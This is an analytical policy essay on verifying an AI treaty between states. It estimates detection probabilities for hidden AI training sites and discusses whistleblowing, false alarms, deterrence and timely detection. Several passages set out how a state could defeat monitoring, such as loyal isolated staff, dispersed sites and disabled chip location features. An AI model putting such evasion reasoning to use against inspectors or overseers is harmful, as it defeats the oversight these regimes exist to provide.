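Koopmanschap and Barten do set a standard for finding hidden sites, under which the search succeeds only when no facility above the threshold remains unknown. That amounts to a detection probability of 100%, which they say cannot be achieved when somebody is hiding the site.

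### Obstacles that the drafters describe

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that outsiders can hardly judge what intelligence agencies can find. Baker and colleagues list the research problems that engineers need to solve for chips, network taps and sensors, but none for whistleblowers, interviews or intelligence. They explain that this is partly because their own research is unclassified. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence could expose a hidden site most directly, so the methods for which a detection probability would be most useful have the least public evidence.

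Much of the monitoring technology doesn't exist yet. Scher and Thiergart judge that the vast majority of the methods they survey need years of research before anyone could use them, and Baker and colleagues write that many of the methods they discuss have yet to be built or stress-tested. There is no public record of anyone testing a complete monitoring system against AI sites that a government was hiding, so nobody can cite a measured detection rate.

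Cheaters would also adapt. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to train large models in a few big data centres while that is allowed, but a ban to push violators towards covert training spread over many sites. A detection rate measured on today's data centres would therefore overstate the chance of catching violators. Records of past cheating are also biased, because they include only the cheating that investigators discovered.

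Some papers don't aim to specify a treaty. Scher and Thiergart picked three goals (locating AI chips, checking that known chips aren't doing a large training run, and confirming that safety tests are run on the right model) mainly because these show the range of available methods. They estimate how feasible each method is and how long it would take to develop, which is more useful for funding research than for deciding how large an inspectorate should be. Koopmanschap and Barten examine only technical feasibility and don't model how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

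### Explanations that have to be inferred

A detection probability is meaningful only for a violation of a given size, and nobody knows how much computing is dangerous. Proposals that leave the threshold open therefore cannot give a meaningful probability. Baker and colleagues treat verifying a limit and justifying it as separate problems. They write that even if inspectors could prove that a model took fewer than a given number of operations, somebody would still have to show that the rule addresses the danger.

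The probability also depends on decisions that negotiators haven't made. According to Scher and Thiergart, physical access to data centres can often substitute for missing technology. A country that admits a hundred inspectors is easier to check than one that admits five, and a researcher can't know in advance how many a country will admit. Harack and colleagues deal with such unknowns by making worst-case assumptions, for example that developers can train across many small sites with little loss of efficiency and that algorithms may improve rapidly. A "yes" under those assumptions is more convincing than one under optimistic assumptions, but a government still can't learn from it how many violations would go undetected.

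Drafters may also be following two nuclear traditions at once. *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay by Panda and James McKeon (2026), distinguishes the IAEA's checks on civilian programmes from the verification of arms-control treaties between states. The IAEA's task lends itself to numerical goals, but arms-control verification has no general form. Parties judge whether the behaviour they observe fits what they agreed, sometimes with very intrusive inspections and sometimes entirely from a distance. Panda and McKeon find that writers on AI often move freely between the two traditions. A drafter who borrows the IAEA's vocabulary for a treaty between the United States and China may still leave it to political judgment whether verification is adequate, as arms controllers have usually done.

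### When several methods fail together

The usual answer to the weakness of each method is to combine them. Harack and colleagues say that all verification tools are imperfect and often have to be used together, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that independent methods raise the probability of detection. The gain can be large. If five methods each have a 30% chance of catching a violation and work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

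1 − (1 − 0.3)^5 = 83%

If the same precaution defeats all five methods, the chance stays at 30%. Most real cases would fall somewhere between. Suppose half of all cheaters are careless, and each method has a 60% chance of catching a careless cheater and no chance of catching a careful one. Each method then catches 30% of violations on average. The five together catch 99% of the careless cheaters and none of the careful ones, or 49% overall. An inspectorate that measured each method separately and assumed they were independent would expect to catch 83%.

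Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification and call them "largely independent". Three are technical: security features built into chips, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully built, is meant to verify compliance on its own, and satellite images are only a supplement. If each layer independently had a 30% chance of catching a violation, the six together would have an 88% chance.

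The claim of independence is most plausible at declared sites. A government that had tampered with the chips' own security features would still have to falsify the readings of power meters that other people build and inspect. A hidden site filled with unregistered chips would have no taps or meters, and the owner could disable any features that reported the chips' location. Detection would then depend mostly on the three layers that rely on people. If each caught 30% of such sites independently, together they would catch 66%, but a small staff, chosen for loyalty and kept apart from everyone else, would weaken all three. The layers share this weakness only in part, because intelligence agencies can also intercept messages and break into computers without a willing informant.

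Whistleblowing has the same problem within a single layer. Baker and colleagues say its effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. If n people know about a site and each independently reports it with probability r, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − r)^n.

| People who know | Chance of a report if r is 1% | Chance if r is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
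| 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |

The argument that a large conspiracy can't keep a secret relies on the higher rate in the left-hand column. But a state can lower everyone's rate to the one in the right-hand column by vetting staff, watching their families or punishing the first person who talks. The low rate also matters most at small sites, which satellites are least likely to find. Nobody has published a value of r for a secret AI project, so confidence in whistleblowers rests largely on guesses about how loyal the staff would be.

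### The price of more alarms

Adding detection methods also adds false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a single search of the world's estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts would give inspectors 100 to 300 innocent sites to visit.

The next table varies how many of the five independent methods must raise an alarm before inspectors act. Each method has a 30% detection probability and a 1% false-alarm rate.

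| Rule for acting | Chance of catching a hidden site | False alarms among 10,000 sites | False alarms among 30,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| One method used alone | 30% | 100 | 300 |
| Any one of the five | 83% | 490 | 1,470 |
| At least two of the five | 47% | 10 | 29 |
| At least three of the five | 16% | 0.1 | 0.3 |

An inspectorate achieves the 83% only if it acts on every alarm, which means hundreds of mistaken visits. If it waits for a second method to agree, it avoids 98% of those visits but misses more than half of the hidden sites. A proposal that claims a high detection probability from many layers should therefore specify when inspectors would act on an alarm. The false alarms may also share causes. A bitcoin mine or a cold store can look suspicious on both an electricity record and an infrared image, so requiring a second alarm wouldn't always prevent a mistaken visit.

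A hundred visits would be far harder to accept than the three or seven a year over which the superpowers disagreed in 1963, partly because of what inspectors might learn. Daley, drawing on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that the access that reassures one side can expose the other's weaknesses. A cluster may serve commercial customers, a laboratory and an intelligence agency at once. A government that fears espionage limits access, which makes the other side more doubtful about compliance and leads it to demand more access.

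Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, as nuclear safeguards do. That would close the loophole of refusing visits to avoid detection, but it could also put a government in breach for protecting a lawful military site from a mistaken visit.

### What probability would be enough?

In November 2026, the month of the Shenzhen meeting, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* through the Safe AI Forum (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They write that verification can help countries pursue shared commitments "with greater confidence" that others are keeping them. They want governments to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check, and they discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. The summary of their findings gives no detection probability.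 In it, they judge an arrangement by whether it is practical and acceptable to both sides, and write that identifying one will take more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry.

Greater confidence is a modest standard, because any method that works at all can meet it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has a hidden site, and a search finds nothing. The government should lower its estimate to 15% if the search had a detection probability of 30%, to 4% if it was 83%, and to 2.4% if it was 90%. All three searches increase confidence. Whether 15% or 4% is low enough to justify holding back its own AI programme depends on what the government would lose if it were wrong.

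A more demanding standard is that monitoring should make cheating a bad bet. In its simplest form, the condition is

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from cheating

This assumes that a cheater keeps the gain even if caught, as a state would if inspectors discovered the model after somebody had copied it. If discovery stops the run in time, the cheater gains only by escaping detection, and the condition becomes

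chance of being caught × penalty > chance of escaping × gain

The table shows the detection probability that monitoring must exceed in each case.

| Penalty compared with the gain | Cheater keeps the gain | Discovery stops the run |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times | 10% | 9% |
| Three times | 33% | 25% |
| Equal | None is enough | 50% |
| One third | None is enough | 75% |
| One ninth | None is enough | 90% |

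A requirement of 90% would thus be exactly right if discovery stopped the run and the penalty were a ninth of the gain. With severe penalties, 10% might be enough. The literature offers little basis for choosing a row. Wasil and colleagues leave to future work how governments should respond to violations and keep the response proportionate. Koopmanschap and Barten also end their analysis at detection. Without a specified penalty, nobody can calculate the detection probability needed to deter violations, which may be another reason why so few proposals state one.

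The gain from cheating is just as uncertain. Daley suggests penalties such as extra inspections or the loss of reciprocal market access. These might outweigh a few months' lead over a rival, but they would hardly deter a government that expected the first superintelligence to give it a lasting monopoly. Such a government might also be too powerful to punish once it had built one. Leaders who shared MIRI's view that superintelligence would probably kill everyone would see no gain in building it, so monitoring would mainly have to catch people who disagreed with that view.

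A government is deterred from cheating by its own estimate of the chance of being caught, which may differ from the true probability. Secrecy about satellites and informants can therefore help if it leads the government to overestimate them, but it can fail badly if the government overestimates its own security.

Detection can deter cheating even if it comes late, since a penalty can follow years after the offence. The rival standard requires inspectors to discover a violation early enough for others to respond. Daley favours this standard, and the IAEA's idea of timely detection is similar. The same monitoring system can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose monitoring has a 20% chance each year of finding a particular hidden site. Over five years, the chance is 67%, which would deter a cheater who kept the gain but faced a penalty three times as large. But on the cautious assumptions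 used earlier, a site with 10,000 H100s needs only twelve days to perform 10^25 FLOP, and the chance of finding it in that time is 0.7%.

Drafters who leave out the probability also avoid saying whether their treaty is meant to stop a catastrophic model or to limit a commercial or military race. If a model could cause a catastrophe as soon as it exists, early discovery has to be the standard, because no later penalty would undo the harm. Deterrence may be enough for a treaty that limits a race.

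### Would a number help?

If a team of forecasters can't agree on how covert projects would go, stating a detection probability such as 80% would make their guesses look more precise than they are. A government might also disarm because it trusted the figure, even though no one had tested the model behind it. And if figures were published for each size of site, cheaters could use them to choose which sizes to build.

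Opponents of an agreement could also exploit a number. Daley, following the historian of verification Nancy Gallagher, describes how this happened in the debate over banning nuclear tests. A bomb exploded in a large enough underground cavity sends out a weaker seismic signal, but how much this would help a cheater depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a comprehensive ban emphasised the assumptions most favourable to a cheater and treated any remaining chance of evasion as disqualifying, while supporters emphasised the difficulty of such concealment and the consequences of discovery. An 80% detection probability for AI sites would let opponents focus on the 20% chance of missing one. Panda and McKeon warn against this kind of worst-case thinking and argue that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than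 technology has.

Leaving out a detection probability doesn't stop opponents from calling an agreement unverifiable, because they can object that its supporters never said how much verification would be enough. The parties also choose a required probability rather than measure it, so they can set one before anybody knows whether inspectors can achieve it. They can demand a 50% chance of finding a 10-megawatt site within 60 days, for example, and then pay for the satellites, staff and access needed to meet that demand. Without a figure, a finance ministry can't tell whether an inspectorate needs 200 people or 2,000. And if inspectors found nothing for five years, nobody could tell whether the country was complying or the search was inadequate.

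Giving a range and testing it is a better way to avoid false precision. Daley wants the parties to test doubts about verification against threat models agreed in advance, with independent replication and published confidence intervals. A panel trusted by both sides would handle sensitive trials, keeping the methods secret but releasing its conclusions and their uncertainty. He cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban, and warns that AI needs much shorter cycles. The American think tank IFP recommended in 2026 that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures, which could provide an official setting for such trials.

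The first trials against disguised sites would give only a rough estimate of the detection probability. If the searchers found seven sites out of ten, the 95% confidence interval would run from 35% to 93%. If they found 70 out of 100, it would run from 60% to 79%.
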